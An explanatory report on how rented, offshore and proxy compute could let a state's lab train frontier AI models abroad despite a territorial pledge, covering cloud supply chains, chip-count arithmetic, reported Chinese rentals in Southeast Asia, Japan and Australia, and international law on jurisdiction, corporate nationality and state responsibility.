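# Covering rented, offshore and proxy compute in a state's AI commitments

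## What are rented, offshore and proxy compute?

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. The lab training the model often does not own the chips that provide this computing power, or compute. Compute is *rented* when the user contracts to use someone else's chips over a network. It is *offshore* when the chips are outside the user's home state, whether the user owns or rents them. It is *proxy* compute when another person or company obtains the chips in its own name on behalf of the real user. All three cause problems when a state promises other states to limit its AI training, because a promise that covers only its own territory leaves out chips that its firms use elsewhere.

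No treaty with such a promise is in force, so this example is invented. State E applies to join an international AI project and, as a condition of entry, pledges that no training run above 10^26 FLOP will take place "on its territory". One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP. The United States used the same threshold to define "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework, while the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10^25, as Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

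E has one leading lab, L. L's subsidiary in a third country, S, signs a contract with R, a reseller (a firm that buys cloud capacity and rents it to its own customers). R's capacity is in a data center in host state H, which has made no commitments. For three months, L's engineers log in from E, send code and data to H, and monitor the training run over the network. Then they copy the finished model back to E. If the model has two trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and each takes up one byte, the file is two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in under half an hour. E has complied with the wording of its pledge, but its lab now has a frontier model that the project doesn't know about.

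A joint project would ask for the pledge because its members share research and chips and hold back from racing one another. They have little reason to do so if an entrant can collect the benefits while its own lab builds a rival model. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, see a similar problem with national rules on cloud companies. They think many countries must adopt such rules to stop AI work from moving to places with laxer oversight.

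### The chain behind one rented run

Seven parties have a part in L's run, although in practice one company may fill several of the places.

| Link | In the example | Knows | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Lab L, in E | The model, the data, the size and purpose of the run | Code, data, the finished model, when to start and stop |
| Contracting company | Subsidiary S | Whom it works for and who funds it; perhaps little about the model | The account, the payments, who receives log-in details |
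| Reseller | R | S's name, the number of chips, the dates and the price; who is behind S only if R asks | Whether to accept S and whether to cut it off |
| Cloud operator | The company running the machines in H | R's name; which chips are busy, how hard and for how long | Access to the machines; it can stop a job |
| Chip owner | The operator, or a company that finances the hardware | Who leases the chips and whether the rent arrives | Sale, lease and repossession |
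| Building owner | A landlord in H | The tenant's name and the power the site draws | Space, electricity, entry to the building |
| Host state | H | Whatever its permits, customs records and reporting laws bring in | Law over everyone on the site, including inspection and seizure |

L knows the most about the run and has the most reason to keep quiet. H has the most physical power over the run but may not know it is happening. Among outsiders, the cloud operator can see the most. Providers hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judge that this is probably enough to tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model, and to add up the compute a job has used. To check what data went into the training or which safety tests the lab ran, a provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data.

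When a reseller is involved, even this limited information is divided between two companies. The operator has the usage record in R's name, and R has the contract in S's name. Neither can connect the run to L without information from the other and an honest answer from S.

Ownership is a poor guide to who uses AI chips. The research institute Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Owners*, its database of who holds the world's AI hardware, that joint ventures and special purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold a particular asset) may own part of the compute it credits to a technology firm. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud operators, also rents capacity from neoclouds, the newer and smaller cloud firms that specialize in AI, and rents it on to its own customers, so it is an operator in some chains and a reseller in others. At Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceXAI owns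 the chips and shares their use with two other companies, Anthropic and Cursor. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A pledge that covered only the chips a lab owns would miss nearly all the compute these two labs use.

The chain can also be short. Google owns and operates chips, and its own lab, Google DeepMind, uses many of them. Heim and colleagues would treat a company like this as a compute provider too, because otherwise a lab could escape the rules by calling its training "internal" and saying it has no customer.

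### How the three forms combine

Compute is rented when the user and the chip owner are different parties, and offshore when the chips are hosted outside the user's home state. In proxy compute, one party signs for the compute and another decides what runs on it. A user may have any one of these without the others.

If L rents from a cloud company inside E, its compute is rented but onshore, and the territorial pledge covers the run. If L builds its own data center in H, the pledge doesn't cover the run, even though L rents nothing. A front company could also rent chips inside E on L's behalf. The pledge would then apply, but an inspector searching the records for L's name would find nothing. The opening example combines rented, offshore and proxy compute. The user could also be one of E's ministries or its intelligence service, with S as a contractor.

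A proxy need not be secret. S counts as one even if L lists it in its annual accounts, because S signs the contract for chips that L uses. Hiding the link takes more work. A law firm might register a company with no visible tie to L and keep the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, off the public record. R is not a proxy as long as it sells to anyone who pays and acts on its own behalf, but it can still unintentionally hide the user from the operator.

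The combination is harder to deal with than any single form because each form removes a different trace. Inspectors whose mandate ends at E's border can't reach offshore chips. Because L rents the chips, it has no purchase records or deliveries for inspectors to find. Using a proxy keeps L's name off the contract, which may be the only document left.

### What kind of cloud service allows training

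The example assumes that L rents infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is basic computing capacity on which the customer runs its own software. This is the natural choice for a frontier lab because it can run its own training code without showing it to anyone. Under platform as a service, the provider also supplies and manages some of the software, such as the tools that schedule jobs across machines, and the customer builds on top of it. Some platforms are flexible enough for a large training run. Software as a service is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a model that a business queries over the internet, and using it does not involve frontier training. Heim and colleagues therefore include IaaS and the more flexible platforms in their scope, but leave out access to ready-made models.

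Microsoft's cloud runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, and OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but does not have operational control of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls it debatable whether this counts as OpenAI's compute, and estimates that including it might add around 25% to the company's total. The question is easier to answer for a pledge about training, because these chips run models that already exist. The useful test is who decides what the chips compute, which on rented infrastructure is the customer.

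### How many chips the pledge is about

The standard unit for this kind of calculation is the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. NVIDIA lists its speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. According to the company's earlier datasheet, NVIDIA (2024), that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero in a fixed pattern, and the speed without it is half as high. Ordinary training makes little use of the shortcut, so the right figure is about 989 trillion.

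No run keeps its chips at full speed, because they wait for data and for one another. At 40% of peak, a common assumption, one H100 running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing 10^26 by that gives about 32,500 chips. This is the size of the order that S must place with R.

The number of chips depends heavily on the assumptions. L needs about 2.9 million chip-days, so it could also use 16,250 chips for 180 days or 97,500 for 30. At 30% of peak speed the 90-day run needs about 43,000 chips, and at 50% about 26,000. Arithmetic precision matters as much. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains, so a lab that trains on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would reach 10^26 operations with about half the chips. A pledge that only counts operations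 treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same.

Other chips enter the sum as H100-equivalents, which express any stock of AI hardware as a number of H100s. Epoch AI calculates these from a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, if the chip supports that format. The conversion is therefore rough for a 16-bit run on a chip whose ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed differs from the H100's.

L's run needs 32,500 chips, which is a very large order for one customer but a small share of the market. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known data center, Colossus 2, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, so L's run would fill about 2% of it. Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, over 600 times what L needs. The chips also don't all have to be in one place. Heim and colleagues wrote in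 2024 that training a large system required chips at a single location, but Epoch AI now lists spreading a run over several clusters among the ways developers could keep scaling up.

### How large frontier runs are in 2026

The largest training run on public record is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which on the assumptions above is equivalent to 162,500 H100s running for 90 days. The estimate is uncertain because it depends largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

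Larger runs may well have happened in private. In the spring of 2026, a commenter under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* thought that roughly 10^27 FLOP was reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The commenter started from the chips each company probably had and assumed three months at 40% of peak speed. The estimate indicates how much compute the labs could have used, but it is weaker evidence of how much they did use.

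In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a reason for caution about such estimates, saying that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Even so, a lab in L's position could apparently build some frontier models without crossing the pledge's line, at home or abroad.

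Within a day, people were arguing about how this affects agreements that rely on counting compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for most of them, since unmonitored compute might already be enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. He supposed that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that training methods new in 2026 cut the number of operations needed to about a third. Both numbers are guesses from outside the company. If they are right, a lab with those methods could now train a model of Fable 5.0's level with 10^26 FLOP, and S could order 32,500 chips for a job that used to take 97,500.

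## How is computing power abroad used today, and how much of it?

An order for 32,500 H100s would not make a lab unusual. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.19 million. Both rent nearly all of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Lab L's run would take up about 2% of OpenAI's capacity or 3% of Anthropic's. The estimates are uncertain (the 90% range for OpenAI runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million), but by the central estimates these two labs account for almost half the compute of the five American developers that Epoch AI tracks. The other three, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, rely mainly on chips owned by their own corporate groups, though Google now also rents some capacity from SpaceX. A pledge that treated renting itself as a warning sign would therefore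 flag almost half of the five developers' compute.

The largest US cloud firms are also building abroad, investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. In the Gulf, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are planning a five-gigawatt AI campus, and Wccftech described its first 200 megawatts as close to opening. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, 200 megawatts would support roughly 180,000, enough for five runs of L's size at once.

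Cross-border use by Chinese firms is much better documented, because US export rules gave them a reason to seek computing power abroad, which drew journalists' attention. The US bars the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, but for years it let Chinese companies rent the same chips elsewhere. In November 2026 it issued a rule against such remote access, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The deals below all predate the rule.

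### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rents Nvidia chips in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal traced how the chips got there, and Tom's Hardware summarized the findings in *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold the chips, which are from its Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, to Aivres, a server manufacturer in California. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Only after INF Tech had signed did Indosat buy 32 racks of 72 chips each from Aivres, for about $100 million. The 2,304 chips were in place by October 2025.

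Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. Washington had added Inspur, a Chinese server company, to the list in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer, but its listing did not stop Aivres, an American firm, from trading. INF Tech said it does no military research, and Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers go through the same checks.

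INF Tech signed the contract in its own name, so anyone who could read it would know who the user was. They would learn less about who else had an interest in the chips. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, also heads Fudan University's AI institute, and the university reportedly had representatives at the negotiations, although it did not sign.

### Tencent in Osaka and Sydney

Tencent's chain is harder to trace because there is an extra company between the user and the provider. Datasection, a Tokyo-listed firm that used to sell data analytics and marketing services, announced in July 2025 that it would install 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Osaka Prefecture for "one of the world's largest cloud service providers". Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) lists the contract at $406 million over three years and omits the customer's name at the customer's request. Datasection's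 direct partner in the deal was NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo company with capital of 10 million yen (about $70,000) and a director who holds 90% of the shares.

The Financial Times named the customer as Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied this. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) quotes Tencent as saying that its use of cloud services was "both transparent and legal". Datasection's chief executive told the Financial Times that contracts go through a partner to protect client data.

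The deal that press accounts usually describe as $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese provider combines the Osaka contract with an $800 million contract for a data center in Sydney. Most of the chips were meant for Australia. In December 2025 Datasection switched the Sydney order to the newer B300 and raised the price to $891 million plus $74 million for setup, according to its *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025). That brings the total to almost $1.4 billion. As of May 2026, Datasection planned to bring about 10,000 B300s into service in Sydney from July and eventually to have 30,000 chips there. A regulator in Japan or Australia who looked only at local sites would see only part of one customer's capacity, under NowNaw's name.

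The Osaka contract also implies a price of roughly $3.10 per chip per hour. At that rate, and with the chip speeds worked out below, renting enough B200s for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost L around $87 million.

### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

Alibaba and ByteDance train their most advanced models in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report summarized in the Tom's Hardware article *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. They lease the capacity from non-Chinese operators based in Singapore and Malaysia. TechSpot reported that one data center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware while staying within the rules.

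These reports don't give the number of chips, but trade figures suggest it is large. The New York Times found that Aivres, the company that supplied Indosat, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Asia Times reports that Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers.

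ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, on a plan to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), which relays another Wall Street Journal report. Aolani said at the time that it was running about $100 million worth of hardware, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026).

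Chinese companies have also begun to run their own sites in the region. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud and data center operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Alibaba warned in November 2026 that the new US rule could affect its plans to build abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). A pledge about cloud contracts would not cover training at such sites.

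Data can also be carried abroad physically. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data for training models there (AFP, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, Fortune, 2025).

### What these leases could train

Comparing the leases with L's run requires the speed of a Blackwell chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, using Epoch AI's figure, equates a B200 to about 2.5 H100s, which makes its peak speed about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. As a check, Datasection (2025) advertised over 10^20 operations a second on 4-bit numbers from its 5,000 B200s, or 2 × 10^16 per chip. If that figure includes the speedup from sparsity, as Nvidia's headline speeds often do, halving it once removes the speedup and halving it twice more converts from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers, which again gives 2.5 × 10^15.

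At 40% of peak speed, one such chip performs about 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. For INF Tech's lease that gives

2,304 × 7.7 × 10^21 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The table applies the same assumptions to the other leases and treats a B300 as equal to a B200 on 16-bit numbers.

| Lease | Chips | In H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 | 5,760 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 508 |
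| Tencent, Osaka | 5,000 | 12,500 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 234 |
| Tencent, Sydney | 10,000 | 25,000 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 117 |
| Tencent, both sites | 15,000 | 37,500 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 78 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 90,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 33 |

If the real peak speed is a tenth lower, INF Tech's figure falls to 1.6 × 10^25 and Tencent's combined figure to just over 10^26. The combined row adds up the computing at both sites, and using it all for a single training run would mean splitting the work between Japan and Australia, which is harder than training in one place.

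Tan argues that it is unclear how much any individual renter could do. He thinks INF Tech's chips are enough to adjust (fine-tune) an existing frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. In 90 days, the chips could supply about 1/28 of the computation used to train Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) and more than a sixth of the amount in E's pledge. They would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 51 days.

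The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with about the same arithmetic speed. INF Tech's chips could do that much computing in about 20 days, or 30 if DeepSeek understated the total by a third, as a ChinaTalk analyst suspects.

INF Tech's lease is also the smallest of the four. The Sydney site alone could pass 10^26 FLOP in under four months, and ByteDance's planned cluster could do so in about a month. So only some single leases are too small for frontier training. This doesn't establish that Tencent or ByteDance has done a training run of that size at these sites, since the same chips could be serving finished models to customers.

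ChinaTalk considers the rented chips as a whole unsuitable for large-scale training because of latency, the delay when data travels over long distances. A commenter on the article argued that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The commenter's argument is stronger. Delays between chips slow training, so a lab could not easily combine clusters scattered across Asia, but the delay between an engineer in Shanghai and a single cluster in Johor matters very little. The Financial Times describes labs already working this way.

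In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). If the accusation is correct, offshore chips have already contributed to a model close to the frontier.

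### State bodies as customers

All the confirmed or reported customers so far are companies. A state's pledge also has to cover its ministries, armed forces and public universities, about which there is much less evidence. Tan writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought access to restricted US technology through clouds in third countries. He does not name them or say how many succeeded, so the figure is evidence of demand but only weak evidence of use.

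Fudan University's reported part in the Jakarta negotiations is more specific and suggests one way for a public institution to benefit from rented chips without appearing as a customer. The claim that servers sold by Aivres reached Chinese firms with links to the military deserves little weight on its own, because it comes from an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026).

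The lack of evidence is no reassurance, because military use of AI "leaves essentially no public trace", as Nick Corvino found when he estimated China's demand for compute in a second ChinaTalk article. He assumed that five state and military-adjacent bodies train models, and his estimates for surveillance and military-related uses were among those he trusted least. An intelligence agency that rented compute through a contractor would not publish accounts, announce orders or publicise its models, as companies do.

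### How much do Chinese firms rent in total?

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The top is about 13 times the bottom because the two ends measure different things.

King's upper estimate of Chinese use starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip companies sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to firms that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier labs use at cloud companies leaves 11 million, and sorting through a leftover category of smaller buyers lowers the figure to 9 million. This is all the capacity that anyone could rent commercially, so Chinese use could equal it only if every other customer in the world rented nothing.

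The lower end is the sum of the Chinese rentals that journalists have reported. It misses unreported deals and depends on the reports being accurate. King thinks the true figure is probably near this end.

ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria arrived at about 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity from a range the analyst has set, adds up the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. His inputs include

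- clusters dedicated to Chinese companies abroad, of which a ByteDance and Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia, is the largest source of uncertainty;
- rentals in American, European and other Asian data centers, based on tender documents and press reports;
- a multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered.

INF Tech's known chip count gets a narrow range, and the Johor cluster gets a wide one.

Zakaria's range is much narrower than King's because he judged which values were plausible, even for the undiscovered deals, where he had the least evidence. He did not have better data about customers. He asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would tell him. The closeness of the figures 670,000 and 1.03 million is only weak confirmation, because both authors relied on press reports and Zakaria then added an allowance for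 what the press had missed.

Corvino's article offers a partial check. He estimated that China needs 2.8 million H100-equivalents for its AI services and training, almost exactly Zakaria's total for chips of every origin. But his estimate assumes that 20% of all Chinese chips are busy at a given moment. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The method also can't separate chips in China from chips that Chinese firms rent in Malaysia.

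By Zakaria's numbers, rental is China's largest single source of AI compute, ahead of domestic chips (about 904,000 H100-equivalents), legal imports (460,000) and smuggled chips (452,000). The US government has not published a better figure. Its export control agency did not quantify the computing involved when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

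Estimates of the total differ, but even the lowest leaves plenty of capacity abroad for breaching a pledge on frontier training. King's lower figure is enough for about 20 runs of L's size at once, Zakaria's for about 30 and King's upper figure for more than 270. The uncertainty does rule out detecting a breach by comparing total capacity abroad with what firms declare. Zakaria's range alone spans 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and L's run would need less than 3% of that.

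### Rental and smuggling

Renting chips abroad is different from smuggling them, though news reports often treat the two as one problem. Smuggling means physically moving chips into China in breach of export law. In March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, whom they accuse of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reported that he has pleaded not guilty. The chips INF Tech rented stayed in Jakarta, where their Indonesian owner had bought them legally.

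Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Known allegations total nearly 300,000. Epoch scaled this figure up to account for undetected cases and combined it with a separate estimate of gray-market sales in China. The estimate excludes cloud rental, which US law generally permitted at the time, subject to sanctions screening and limits on use. Adding it to King's or Zakaria's rental estimate therefore should not count the same chips twice, but adding it to Zakaria's total of 2.8 million would, because that total already includes smuggled chips.

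The same intermediary can be involved in both renting and smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers and of letting chips disappear from its data centers. A pledge limited to E's territory would cover smuggled chips that end up there, but their owner has a strong reason to hide them. It would not cover chips rented abroad, even if they are in a licensed building whose operator announces the contract to its shareholders, as Datasection did.

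## Who answers in law for a training run abroad?

L's run on rented chips in H raises three legal questions that are easy to confuse: whether E may make rules for what L does there, whether E's officials may enforce those rules there, and whether E has broken its promise to the other states if L trains the model anyway. Broadly, E may make the rules but may not enforce them in H, and it isn't responsible for L's conduct unless the treaty makes it so. *Jurisdiction* is the power to make and enforce rules, and *state responsibility* is the law on whose conduct counts as the state's own. An unwilling entrant can therefore have enough jurisdiction to stop L without breaking any promise if it chooses not to.

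### Making rules for conduct abroad

A state normally needs a link to the conduct it regulates. The usual links are territory, nationality and effects.

Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. L's engineers log in from E and send code and data from there, so E can forbid anyone within its borders to direct a frontier training run, wherever the chips are. H can regulate the same run because the machines are on its territory. The country where L registered S can make rules for S, so none of the three states has exclusive jurisdiction over the run.

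A state can bind its own citizens and companies abroad on the basis of nationality, including citizens who travel to work on a training run. Chinese law, for example, could have applied to the Chinese members of the team that reportedly flew from China to Malaysia with hard drives in 2025, even while they were there. E could likewise forbid its citizens to work on a training run in H, but it could not use nationality to bind their foreign colleagues, or R if R is a foreign company.

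The effects link covers conduct abroad that does harm at home. Competition authorities use it against foreign cartels that raise domestic prices. It is the most contested of the three links, and it fits a training run poorly, because a finished model can sit on a server in H without having harmed anyone. A risk of future harm is a weak basis for prosecuting foreigners, though other members of the project might argue that a rival frontier model endangers them. The United States claims a further link through American chip technology, but few other states could make a similar claim.

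The classic case on jurisdiction arose from a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926, when the French steamship *Lotus* sank the Turkish *Boz-Kourt*, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French ship's officer of the watch. France argued, in submissions that WorldCourts reproduces with the judgment, that only the courts of the ship's flag state could try him. In *The Case of the SS “Lotus”* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey. It held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless international law permits it, but that a state's own courts may judge conduct abroad unless a rule forbids it. Since the damage fell on a Turkish ship, the Court treated the offence as if it had partly happened in Turkey.

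Lawyers have attacked the permissive half of this ruling ever since. Judge Loder argued in dissent that a state's criminal law could not extend to what foreigners did on foreign territory (*Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*), and Serdy (2026) writes that the judgment now meets near-universal disapproval. E can ban people from directing frontier training from inside its borders without relying on the permissive half, because such a ban rests on E's authority over its own territory. Even Loder accepted that a state's criminal law applies to everyone within its borders.

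### Enforcing the rules

The other half of *Lotus*, the ban on exercising power abroad, still applies and limits what E can do in H. E's inspectors can't enter the data center, copy its records or switch off the machines unless H agrees, by treaty or case by case. An order from a court in E has no force in H unless H's law provides for it, and H's law may forbid the operator from handing over a customer's data.

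L's offices, bank accounts and most of its staff are in E, so E can fine L, prosecute the managers who approved the run, or order L to produce S's contract, the log-in records and the training code. E can also reach engineers who worked in H when they return, and the model once L copies it back. But all of this depends on E's own authorities, which won't act if E secretly welcomes the run.

### The subsidiary's nationality

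E's rules for its nationals bind L, but S usually has a different nationality. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). A holding company founded in Toronto in 1911 ran an electricity business in Catalonia through Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries. A Spanish court declared the holding company bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain, arguing that Belgians held 88% of the shares and had suffered the real loss.

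The International Court of Justice (1970) dismissed the claim. Under the traditional rule, the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose law it was incorporated and where it has its registered office. For Barcelona Traction that was Canada, regardless of who owned the shares. By the same rule, S belongs to the country where L registered it, even if L owns all of S and every instruction comes from E. L can choose that country freely, as Barcelona Traction's founders did.

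The rule is less rigid than it sounds. The Court was deciding which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, not which states may regulate it. It noted that some states also consider where the management sits or who owns most of the shares, and that no single test of a "genuine connection" had won general acceptance. When they had a strong enough reason, states have also disregarded a company's legal form and looked at who controls it. Laws on enemy property did this during the world wars so that the enemy could not profit from the anonymity of the corporate form, and they applied even to companies with the nationality of the state that passed the law. The members of an AI project could similarly agree to treat S as a company of E because L controls it.

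Without such an agreement, E can still work through L. As the Court explained, shareholders can't use a company's assets and normally can't sue in its name, but they can replace its officers. E can therefore order L to vote its shares in S for directors who will end the contract with R. It can also forbid L from giving S money, code, data or staff, and from accepting the finished model. These orders concern L's own conduct, so S's nationality doesn't matter.

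How well they work depends on how the two companies are connected. If L owns all of S, an order to replace the directors should be enough. If L holds 30%, the other owners can outvote it. If a law firm has set up S with no shares in L's name, L has no votes, but S still can't train L's model without L's code and engineers. A ban on supplying the code and engineers covers this case too, provided E finds out about S.

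Courts can also "lift the corporate veil", which means disregarding the company and dealing with the people behind it. The Court listed preventing "the evasion of legal requirements or of obligations" among the accepted reasons for doing this, and thought it admissible in international law as well. But it called lifting the veil exceptional and did not do so to help Belgium. A shell company that exists only to hide L's run would be a good candidate. If S has its own staff and other customers, a court would probably not lift the veil.

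### When a run is the state's own act

E's power to stop L does not determine whether E is legally responsible for L. The standard text on state responsibility is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The General Assembly took note of the Commission's articles in December 2001. States have never turned them into a treaty, but courts treat the central rules as customary law, which binds states without a signature. By default, a state is not responsible for private conduct, and the articles set out when conduct counts as the state's.

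Article 4 covers state organs at every level, from the cabinet to a local council, even when their acts are commercial. If E's defence ministry or one of E's provinces rents chips in H, the resulting run is E's own act. Under Article 7 this holds even if the agency exceeds its authority or disobeys orders, so E can't excuse itself by disowning a rogue laboratory in its intelligence service.

Article 5 extends the rule to bodies outside the government that have public powers by law, but only when they use those powers. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as the state's conduct but whose ticket sales don't. If E's law gives a national AI institute the power to certify models, its certificates are acts of E, but a training run to develop its own product probably isn't. Training runs by state-owned labs can also fall outside the rule,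 because state ownership alone doesn't bring them under it. Those by a public university might too, unless E's law or the university's actual role makes it a state organ.

Article 8 deals with private people and firms that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct at issue. The International Court of Justice set a strict standard for control in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court held it responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses in general, because that would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses.

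The International Court of Justice applied the same test in 2007, when it decided Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia over the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men at Srebrenica in 1995. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs substantial money and military support and had paid some of their officers' salaries, but the Court held that this did not make the genocide Serbia's act. Bosnia had to show that Belgrade had instructed or effectively controlled each operation, and general influence over the Bosnian Serb army was not enough. The Court also found that the army did not have the "complete dependence" on Belgrade that would have put it on the same footing as a state organ.

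This standard makes it hard to hold E responsible for L. The run could still be private even if E paid for half of it, exempted L from tax and placed an official on L's board. If a minister of E instructed L to train the model in H, the run would be E's act. E would also be responsible if L were state-owned and E used its shares specifically to bring about the run. The other members would have to prove that E did one of these things, and the evidence would be in E's files.

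Some judges find the test too strict. In the *Tadić* case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred "overall control", which requires a state to help plan and supervise military operations but not to command each one. When the International Court of Justice (2007) ruled on Srebrenica, a dissenting judge argued that overall control was the better test where a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. If applied to companies, overall control might cover an AI program that E plans and supervises together with L. But the court's majority kept to effective control, so a project's members can't count on the looser test.

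Under Article 11, a state can also adopt private conduct as its own after the fact. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed it and decided to continue it. Verbal approval alone is usually not enough. E would not adopt L's run by congratulating L on the model, but it probably would if it declared an unfinished run to be a state project and kept it going.

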